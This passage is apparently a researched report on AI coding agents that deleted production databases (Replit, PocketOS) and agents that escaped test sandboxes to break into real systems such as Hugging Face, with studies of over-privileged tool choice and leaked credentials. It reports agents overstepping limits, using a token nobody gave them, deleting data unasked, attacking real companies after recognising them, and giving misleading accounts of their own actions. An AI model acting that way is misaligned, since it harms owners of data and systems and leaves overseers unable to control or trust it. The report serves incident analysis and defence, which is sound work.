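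A permission prompt is a stronger barrier because the harness waits for a person to answer. But Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of the prompts in Claude Code, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. They weren't working on their own systems, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, a prompt shows a command and leaves the person to work out its effect, and Grigorev also misjudged `terraform destroy` when he saw it before it ran.

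Anthropic instead uses a second model to compare each risky action with what the user asked for. This helps enforce the user's instructions, but the check let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" does not clearly cover overwriting the project's shared history.

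### What an agent's confession is worth

When Lemkin questioned Replit's agent after the deletion, it said it had panicked on seeing empty query results and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". At his request, it also rated the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. Much of the coverage treated these replies as an admission and gave panic as the explanation.

A model generates an explanation of its own actions the same way it generates any other text. It receives the conversation so far, including the record of its commands and the user's question, and produces a likely continuation. After a deletion and an angry "why?", an apology with a human-sounding motive is a likely continuation, whether or not anything resembling that motive led to the command. The explanation could still be right, but the reader can't tell from the reply alone. The same agent wrongly told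 Lemkin that the data was beyond recovery, and Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged that claim.

Futurism raises the same doubt about the account given by the founder of PocketOS, a start-up that lost its database to another coding agent, because it relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis. Out of a similar concern, Anthropic withholds the agent's own messages from its checking model, since the agent could generate persuasive reasons for a bad action. In Anthropic's tests of overeager behaviour, the check was less accurate when it included both those messages and the tools' output.

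Records made at the time are better evidence than an agent's account. AWS staff could tell Grigorev that the request had explicitly included deleting the backups. The shadow-database explanation is also credible, because anyone can check how Prisma behaves when it gets the wrong address. An agent's account can help find the right command or log entry, but it is weak evidence of why the model produced the command.

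### How often agents choose the more powerful tool

Incidents reach the news because they are dramatic, so they can't show how common such choices are. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured a related tendency with 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, business and healthcare. In each scenario the agent had a task and six tools, three of them standard and three with more privilege than the task required. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each of the six tools could complete the task alone.

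The first call to each standard tool returned a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and a second call succeeded. The more powerful tools always worked on the first call. In one scenario, the user asked the agent, a small model called Qwen3-4B, to enrol a student in a biology course. It tried the normal enrolment tool and got a message to retry. Instead, it switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the enrolment rules.

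The researchers gave each agent up to five turns and counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying every standard tool. Six of the eleven models made such a choice in more than 30% of scenarios, with Qwen3-8B the highest at 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In the database scenarios alone, the rate ranged from 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 67.5% for Llama-3.1-8B.

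Many models chose powerful tools much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 started with one in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after a single standard tool failed and in 35 after two failed. Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably help. One such method sharply reduced Qwen2.5-7B's harmful behaviour, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices worked better, bringing Qwen3-8B's rate down to about 27%.

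The study's tools were simulated, and real tasks rarely come with six interchangeable ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models than those tested. A more important limit for Lemkin's situation is that all six tools were authorised and the agents in the main test had no instruction to avoid powerful ones, so the headline figure measures what agents prefer without such an instruction.

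Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, come closer to testing an instruction. In October 2026 they ran all 544 scenarios on eight models, with and without an instruction to use the minimum necessary permissions. It also told the agent to retry a failed tool, or try others at the same privilege level, first. In a further condition, they added a label to each tool's description showing how much privilege it carried. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool at any point:

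| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 71.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.7% | 74.4% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

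These figures are mostly much higher than the over-privileged rates because they include agents that tried all three standard tools once before using a powerful one. Those agents still didn't need the powerful tool, since a second call to any standard tool would have worked. The instruction looks much more effective when measured by the over-privileged rate. For example, it cut that rate for Qwen3-8B from 56.6% to 29.8%, but the model still used a powerful tool about as often as it did without the instruction, only later.

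GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction far better, so the weakness varies greatly between models. Even a 2% rate would be high for an agent that works on a production database every day and can delete it, although this test is weak evidence of the rate in real use. Caution also meant fewer completed tasks. Without the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically tried each standard tool once, reported the errors and stopped, completing only about a fifth of its tasks. The instruction, which included advice to retry, raised that to 32%.

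## What happens when an agent finds a credential nobody gave it?

The agents in those three cases used logins that people had supplied. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, with a token that nobody had given it. The company's founder had created the token for a different job, and it was still in a file.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and its model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By Crane's account:

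1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed a token for this, so it went looking and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service.
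4. It sent the token in a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands.
5. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database and its backups. This took nine seconds.

The request had two parts that mattered, a header with the token and a command that named the volume:

```
Authorization: Bearer [token]
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "...") }
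```

Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the later steps. It prints the same request and says that the request deleted a production volume. The evidence for the earlier steps comes from Crane, who was there but relied partly on the agent's own explanation. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That would fit the task it was working on, but like the Replit agent's talk of panic, it is weak evidence of what led to the command.

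Some retellings get basic facts wrong. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane places it on a Friday afternoon, the day after Railway's 23 April announcement, which makes it the 24th. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent found an AWS key, but Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token, and the agent sent its request to Railway's address.

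### The recovery

Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and warned in its documentation that wiping the volume would delete them too. The newest backup Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. After he restored it, his customers had no record of the people who arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

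Crane announced on 26 or 27 April (reports differ by a day) that the data had been recovered. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" for every customer at another site, in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. The agent's request had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard.

Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Crane gives the same figure, but says he had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion and received a reply. The 30 minutes therefore excludes the time before Crane and Railway's team connected, and PocketOS had waited more than a day for the restoration to start.

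Later accounts often leave out the recovery. Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a nine-second deletion after which nobody could recover the backups. Both accounts match what Crane believed on the Saturday, but Railway has since said that the customer has all its data back. In an announcement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane confirmed the recovery but didn't say whether any data was missing.

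Other customers can't count on a recovery like PocketOS's. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, a customer who had wiped a database by mistake was told that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had set up backups. The customer then cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for an engineer.

### Why the token worked

The token the agent found was a bearer token, so Railway's server checked only that it was valid and covered the requested action. The server could not distinguish between a request from Crane, one from a script Crane had written, and one from an agent that had found the token a minute earlier. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "got the same answer a CI job would have", meaning an automated job that tests and installs software.

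Railway offers three kinds of token for its API, which Railway's *Public API* lists with what each can reach:

| Token | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can access, in every workspace |
| Workspace token | Everything in one workspace |
| Project token | One environment, such as staging, in one project |

The token in the file was an account token, according to Abdelwahab. The agent's request is consistent with this, because project tokens go in a different header from the one the agent used. So the token, which Crane had made for managing web addresses, could also delete any volume in the account. Crane says he didn't know this and would never have stored the token if he had.

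Other companies let customers restrict a token further. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, warns customers of its Flagship service that anyone with a token can use it, but also lets them choose whether the token can read or write, restrict it to certain network addresses and set an expiry date. At PocketOS, an address restriction would not have helped if Crane normally used the token on the machine where the agent was running, because the agent's request would have come from an approved address. An expiry date would have helped only if it had already passed. A token restricted to domain commands would have stopped the deletion even if the agent had found it and tried to use it.

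### Did the agent exceed its privileges?

Whether the agent exceeded its granted privileges or only had excessive permissions depends on whether anyone gave it the token.

Cooper's description suggests that someone did give the agent the credential. He told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted a fully permission API token". This description has some merit, because PocketOS ran the agent where it could read the file and set up nothing to stop it. On this reading, the agent had excessive permissions and used them badly, much as the Replit agent did.

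It seems more accurate to say that nobody gave the agent this token, and that it exceeded its privileges by using it. Crane had made the token for a different job, and the agent found it in a file unrelated to its task. If everything an agent can read counts as given to it, so do the passwords saved in the developer's browser and any key a colleague left in a shared folder, and the agent could hardly exceed its privileges without exploiting a software flaw. A token in the `.env` file of the project an agent is working on would be a harder case, since developers expect the programs they run there to load that file.

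The excessive permissions belonged to the token. Domain work needed a few commands, and the token permitted all of them. The two faults are separable:

- If the token had covered only domains, the agent would still have used a credential that nobody gave it, but the deletion would have failed.
- If Crane had handed the agent the same token and asked it to add a domain, a deletion would have been within the permissions he gave it, though he would have wanted it no more than he did in April.

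PocketOS had both faults. Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority also applies here. Nobody had given the agent permission to delete the volume, but it had the authority to do so as soon as it could read the file and reach Railway over the network.

It is less clear that the agent also disobeyed an instruction, though Crane calls its reply a confession that it broke every safety rule it had. The agent does seem to have broken one rule it quoted, which was against guessing. Another rule it quoted forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them, but deleting a volume is not a git command. The agent extended that rule to cover the deletion when Crane asked it to explain. A careful person would have understood that a ban on overwriting a project's history also meant leaving the customer database alone, but the agent had to infer this before it acted.

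### What Crane blamed, and the replies

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they affected every customer with live data there.

He complains that Cursor advertised protection it didn't deliver. He quotes its documentation on guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, and its promise that Plan Mode limits an agent to reading until the user approves a plan. He also recalls that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, after an agent deleted files despite being told not to run anything. But he doesn't say whether Plan Mode was on in April, or whether he had set Cursor to ask before it ran commands, so an outsider can't tell whether a guardrail failed or was switched off.

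Cursor doesn't seem to have responded publicly. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but had no reply to report on 29 April, and Tom's Hardware found no statement from either company.

Railway changed its service after Crane objected that one API request could delete a production volume with no confirmation. A simple "are you sure?" prompt would add little protection, since a program that can send a deletion request can usually confirm it too. Crane therefore wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person. Railway instead now keeps volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. This suits automated scripts better than a text message would, and it would have been enough for Crane, who noticed the loss within minutes.

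Deletions made on Railway's dashboard already had this delay. The command the agent used was part of the documented API, though Cooper described it as a "legacy endpoint" that lacked the delay. PocketOS was not the only customer affected. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee tells a customer whose volume disappeared on 13 April that API deletions are immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applies only to the dashboard.

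The two sides also disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. That is wrong as a general claim, because before the incident Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens limited to one environment. Abdelwahab replies that "the right scope existed", but concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced one with too much access.

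His reply may concede too little. Railway limits project tokens by environment, not by type of command. If Crane needed to change the domains of his live service, he would have needed a token for the production environment, which also contained the production volume. That token might have allowed the same deletion, unless Railway blocks project tokens from using that command. It does block them from some commands. Well before the incident, a customer posting as pascal found that a project token could look up a whole project but got an error when used to look up one service directly.

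Limits like that can also push people towards broader tokens. In the forum thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, jjao couldn't get a command to work with a workspace token, and another user said the command needed an account token. jjao hadn't known that workspace tokens were a separate kind. A developer who finds a token that works is likely to keep it and has little reason to look up what else it can do.

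Crane also criticized Railway's new server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. Railway had promoted the server the day before the deletion, and Crane argued that it used the same flawed permissions. Abdelwahab answers that its users log in through a browser, choose which projects to share and leave no token on the disk. He adds that an agent cannot "go rogue" because the server has a fixed set of tools. That is true if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. The agent at PocketOS didn't use the MCP server, and any agent with a shell can still call the API directly if it finds a token.

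Many people blamed Crane himself. When a customer asked about the incident on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one person replied that people would be fine if they didn't keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did". The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which trains journalists in digital security, attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. Crane describes no such decision. He had set the agent to work in staging and didn't know that the token gave access to anything beyond domains. He could still have found out what the token allowed and kept a recent backup with another provider.

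*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which reconstructs AI-caused losses for insurers, gives the incident the lowest score for control because neither PocketOS nor Railway had a technical barrier enforcing the rule against touching production. The agent could read a broad token at PocketOS, and a single request to Railway deleted the data and its backups. This assessment seems right. A better-behaved model would have stopped and asked, but a narrower token or a delayed deletion would have protected the data from this model and from any other program that misused the token.

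### How secrets end up in files

Programmers leave secrets (passwords, keys and tokens) in files for ordinary reasons. For example, someone testing a script might paste a token into the code, meaning to move it later. If they save that version to git, the token stays in the project's history even after they delete the line, and an agent with shell access can search the whole history with one command.

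Configuration files are another common place to find credentials, because programs read their settings from them. *Revisiting Third-Party Library Detection* (2025) examined open-source Android projects and found that developers often save these files to the repository with the secrets still inside, and that the secrets remain there from one release to the next. Cloud keys were disproportionately common in files that build tools had generated. Developers may never open those files, so they may not know that they contain a key.

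Logs can also contain secrets, because a program that records each failed request in full for debugging also records the token in the request's header. Agents have added new places to find secrets. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The model may read a password that a skill's author wrote into the plain-language instructions or that a script printed. Most tools that scan for secrets look for typical patterns in code and do not check these instructions or printed output.

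The Android study also found 829,580 secrets in 682 projects, or 19.2% of the projects it scanned. The share of projects is more informative than the total because some projects had exceptionally many secrets. Such a scan finds text that looks like a secret but doesn't test whether the secret still works.

Web pages expose far fewer credentials, but for a long time. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) describes an earlier crawl of 10 million pages that found 1,748 distinct credentials for 14 cloud and software providers. Most were in JavaScript files, which a website sends to every visitor's browser. They stayed exposed for twelve months on average. Publicly exposed tokens also helped AI agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026.

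The largest count comes from GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for detecting secrets. It reported 23.8 million secrets in public code added to GitHub during 2024, and at least one secret in 4.61% of the public repositories it scanned. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that these figures are not a census, because they depend on what the company's detectors recognise and how they treat duplicates. Differences in detection methods, duplicate handling and the projects scanned probably explain much of the gap between 4.61% and 19.2%.

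None of these scans would have counted the PocketOS token, which was on a developer's machine. Private files are harder to study, and developers may be less careful with them because they don't expect strangers to see them. The closest figure is from a survey by Krause and colleagues, cited in the study of agent skills, in which 30.3% of developers said they had encountered a leaked secret. That figure covers leaks of every kind, so it is little help in estimating how many forgotten tokens an agent could find on a typical laptop.

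A forgotten token on a private laptop used to matter mainly if a thief or malware got to it. An agent working on that laptop reads files as part of its job and can try a token as soon as it finds one. Railway now tells agents never to write tokens into code or print them back to the user. But for coding agents on a user's own machine, Railway recommends its command-line program, which saves the user's login on that machine, so there is still a usable credential where the agent works. A team can delete tokens it no longer needs, which takes effect immediately at Railway, or keep credentials where the agent can't read them.

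## Can an agent break into a database that no one gave it access to?

The agent at PocketOS found a working token in a file it could read. In 2026, agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models went further and broke into other organisations' live systems through weak passwords and software flaws. They reached at least two production databases, one at a company that Anthropic hasn't named and one at Hugging Face. Neither Anthropic nor Hugging Face reports that an agent changed anything in those databases, but the agents wrote to other live systems.

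### What a break-in supplies

A break-in doesn't remove the need for a network path, a credential and a privilege. It supplies whichever of these the agent lacks. Four kinds of weakness come up in the incidents below:

| Weakness | What an intruder gets from it |
|---|---|
| Weak password | A login that the server accepts, with all the rights of that account |
| Unauthenticated endpoint, an address on a server that answers anyone | Whatever the endpoint can do, with no credential at all |
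| SQL injection, a flaw that makes a web application pass a visitor's text to its database as part of a command | Use of the application's own database login |
| Code execution flaw, which makes a server run an intruder's commands | The server's place on the network and any credentials stored there |

An intruder who gets in through a flawed program usually acts with that program's permissions, so whether the intruder can write to the database often depends on what an administrator allowed the program to do long before. In most break-ins, the agent's write access still comes from a person, who gave it to the program the agent took over.

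### Six runs out of 141,006

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents and published the results nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access, and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations.

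All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine on the network to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. According to its prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment Anthropic was using. The prompt didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds to its released products.

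In one scenario, the invented company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target in four runs, found the real company instead and attacked it. It extracted credentials for the company's applications and infrastructure and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considers this the most serious impact it found. Anthropic mentions no changes to those rows and doesn't say whether the model could have changed them. The model's written reasoning shows that it recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but it continued the attack each time. In two of the runs, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

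Claude Mythos 5 did write to a public system when it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a registry of Python software where anyone can open an account and publish. Early in the run, it noted in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems it could see gave the year as 2026. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package collected credentials there, which Claude used to get further into the company's infrastructure. Anthropic reports no database access in this case.

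The third model was an internal research model, newer than the other two. Unable to reach its fictional target, it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's web application, using SQL injection and credentials from an exposed debugging page. SQL injection works only if a database runs the intruder's text, so the model must have gotten a real database to run some of its commands. Anthropic doesn't say what those commands read or changed. The model later found that the compromised machine was in a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

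Anthropic finds the pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warns against reading much into three uncontrolled incidents. The warning is justified, because each model faced a different scenario, and the research model came across a clear sign that its target was real, which Mythos 5 may never have seen. The research model also stopped only after breaking in, when it could already have made an unwanted write. Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse, since it carried on in four runs after recognising a real system.

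The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, can't be used to estimate how often agents break into systems, because Anthropic doesn't say how many of the reviewed runs had an open connection and because the model is asked to attack something in a capture-the-flag prompt. The incidents are better evidence that a break-in can take little skill. Claude relied on basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and unauthenticated endpoints, and found no complex flaws. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

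### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents needed more skill and did far more during a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model OpenAI sells, also took part. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking to test what the models could do. The models ran in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

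The technical report that OpenAI published about the incident gives this sequence:

1. By 9 July 2026, agents had reached the public internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied the sandbox with software packages.
2. On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform.
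3. On 11 July, agents uploaded malicious datasets that exploited flaws in the servers where Hugging Face processes its users' data. One flaw revealed files on a server, including the credentials in its environment variables. Another let the agents run commands there.
4. From those servers they harvested more credentials and took full control of at least one machine. Then they gained administrator-level access to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that one control system manages together.
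5. On 12 and 13 July, they read more private data and copied private code, until Hugging Face cut off their access.

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's own reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, published on 27 July 2026, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside the company's systems.

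OpenAI and Hugging Face differ on how far the agents' administrator access went. OpenAI reports that the agents gained it on one cluster. In Hugging Face's timeline, they gained it on two clusters within one second, according to *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, which sells access-management software. Hugging Face had set up a single credential with full rights on many clusters, and the agents reached most of the clusters that accepted it.

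OpenAI also invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without authorisation and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored them worked, rather than to steal the test answers, as early reports had assumed. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do.

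### Which database the agents reached

Early accounts disagree about whether the AI agent reached a Hugging Face database. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to "internal datasets" and to credentials that its services use. On Hugging Face, a dataset is a collection of data for training or testing models, not a database. Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) wrote of "internal databases". *Hugging Face Breach*, an analysis by the security company SOC Prime, reports that OpenAI's first statement said its models had breached Hugging Face's production database.

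The timeline of 27 July shows that the agents got into one database, which belongs to the datasets server, an internal service that processes datasets and lets users search them. The database runs on MongoDB, which stores records as documents instead of table rows. The agents logged in with a static password, meaning one that stays valid until someone changes it, which was in the environment variables of a processing server. Delinea puts the login at 19:59 on 11 July, six minutes after the agents had taken full control of a machine in the cluster.

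The agents exploited software flaws to take over machines that had network access to this database. They didn't need another flaw to open it, because the password was in an environment variable, much like the `DATABASE_URL` on a developer's laptop.

The agents read from this database and, as far as Hugging Face can tell, never wrote to it. The company found no write from the machines involved in the database's audit log for the whole period, and no bulk extraction in its network logs. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* calls these "bounded findings", because they cover only the machines and logs that the company examined, and a small amount of data could have left unnoticed. The audit log also doesn't show what the password allowed. It may well have permitted writes that the agents never attempted, since servers that process datasets have to save their results somewhere.

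The agents tried and failed to connect to Hugging Face's main production database, which serves its public site, the Hub. SOC Prime reports that a private network link and a list of approved addresses blocked them. Without a network path to the database, a stolen password would not have let them in.

OpenAI's first statement was therefore misleading but not quite false. The datasets server is a live service that depends on its database, which makes this a production database in the usual sense. But most readers would have taken the phrase to mean the main database.

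The accounts also differ over five datasets that seemed to contain material from ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. SOC Prime places them inside the MongoDB database. But *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology company noze, lists them separately from the database, as does Delinea. OpenAI describes agents using stolen credentials to fetch private dataset rows and files through other routes. It seems more likely that the datasets were stored elsewhere and that the only customer data exposed in the database was a log of searches. Hugging Face has also softened its description of the datasets, now saying that their names and contents suggested a link to the tests instead of calling them answer keys.

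### What the agents wrote

Although the audit log showed no writes, the agents changed plenty of other things:

| System | Read | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Database at the company Opus 4.7 attacked | Access to several hundred rows | Nothing reported |
| Hugging Face's datasets-server database | Some records | Nothing found in the audit log |
| Hugging Face's main database | Nothing, because the connection failed | Nothing directly |
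| Hugging Face's clusters | Stored secrets, including one object with 136 keys | New containers, some with full control of their machine |
| Hugging Face's private code | Four repositories | A change to one repository, which never reached a release |
| OpenAI's package service | Stored packages and credentials | New administrator accounts, plugins and settings |

Delinea notes that every destructive request the agents sent to Hugging Face's cloud provider was a dry run, which reports whether a command would be allowed without carrying it out. The agents may have been avoiding damage or only checking what they were permitted to do, and it's unclear which from the requests alone.

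OpenAI reports that an agent modified a private code repository and opened a draft proposal for a change, which nobody merged. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches. Both accounts can be true, because someone had deleted the branch before the review. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the agents had write access but nothing they wrote shipped to users.

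Agents also created new repositories on the Hub with the credentials of real users, which those users had accidentally made public. The Hub has to record each new repository somewhere, presumably in its main database. If so, the agents used the website to add records to a database they couldn't connect to. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agents had no permission on the database but had the authority of any user of the site. That authority didn't let them edit or delete arbitrary records. Still, an account of who can write to a database should include the people and programs that can write through an application.

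The package service is a clearer case of agents gaining write access. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to Artifactory to fetch software. In late June, before the Hugging Face intrusion, agents exploited an unknown flaw to turn this ordinary login into administrator access, and one of them created a permanent user account. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. A service like this normally keeps its user accounts in a database, so each new account was probably a new record there. OpenAI also fully rebuilt "the relational database" as part of its recovery work, though the report doesn't say that agents had damaged it.

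In the other incidents, the agents mostly used rights that people had given to someone else. Here the administrator rights came from the flaw, which made Artifactory issue a valid administrator token to a caller who wasn't entitled to one. OpenAI had let the agents use the service, but no one had authorised them to administer it. Whether Artifactory's database counts as a production database is a matter of judgement. It served OpenAI's research rather than its customers, but it was live, and the company's staff had to respond when heavy use by the agents brought it down on 4 July.

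### Would it happen outside a hacking test?

The intrusions at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three organisations happened under unusual conditions. The agents had been told to hack something, ran without the safeguards of the released products and had internet access that nobody intended. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI makes a similar claim in its report about its production guardrails. Both companies are judging their own products, but a filter built to stop hacking would plausibly have caught much of this.

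An agent doesn't seem to need an order to hack, however. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training received a spreadsheet task with links to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it an impossible task. The agent tried to get online by attacking Artifactory, one of the few tools it had, and failed. Five days later, another agent needed a missing file of protein data. It found a Hugging Face user's token that was already public and used it to search for the file. Both agents had hit an obstacle in ordinary office or research work.

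Researchers outside the company have described similar behaviour. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports their findings that, also in May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of Ruby software, with 2,000 packages and tried to steal API keys. OpenAI replied that the agents' tasks were benign. This answers the suspicion that someone had told them to attack RubyGems, but it makes the behaviour more worrying, because it means harmless tasks led to attempted theft.

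For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours tracing OpenAI agents that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September 2026. The agents were apparently gathering public statistics on topics such as health and prescriptions. The investigators found that the agents had got into staging environments and probed other websites, including those of the Mayo Clinic and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The investigators report no access to a production database, but they worked only from public data and could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive records.

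Agents other than OpenAI's also take shortcuts through tests. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has documented models that recognised the structure of a test and looked for an easier way to pass it. An incident involving the institute also came up during the Hugging Face investigation, but OpenAI has said it was separate.

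During ordinary tasks, agents attempted one attack that failed, used exposed credentials and visited staging systems. None of them is known to have written to someone's production database. These cases show that, to finish a routine assignment, an agent can start looking for a way around a barrier even when no one has told it to attack.

### Ordinary weaknesses or new capability?

Many security specialists see the Hugging Face intrusion as an ordinary failure to manage access. According to noze, the decisive weaknesses were in identities rather than code. It points to a credential shared across clusters, a signing key that a compromised program could read, and a network key left where the agents could find it. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* argues that after the first code execution, nearly every step used credentials that the systems were built to accept or permissions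 they had already granted. Delinea breaks the escalation into twelve steps. In ten, the agents read something, and in the other two they made tokens from material they had already read.

Delinea sells products that address this problem, so it has a reason to favour the explanation. But its facts come from Hugging Face, which described its own mistakes. Anthropic's incidents support the same explanation even more strongly. A weak password on a live system exposes a company to any intruder, and a moderately skilled person could have done everything Claude did there.

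One reason to credit the agents' capability is that they found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, which its developer, JFrog, confirmed and fixed. Without those flaws, the agents would have stayed in the sandbox. They also had to find a path through weaknesses that different teams had probably left in place for a long time. Although Delinea emphasizes credentials, it agrees that no single step was remarkable and that the hard part was finding the sequence.

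The agents also worked quickly, going from running code on one processing server to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, 7,677 took place on 11 July. Hugging Face concludes in its timeline that "Machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". noze quotes this line with approval, although it thinks the main lesson isn't about AI.

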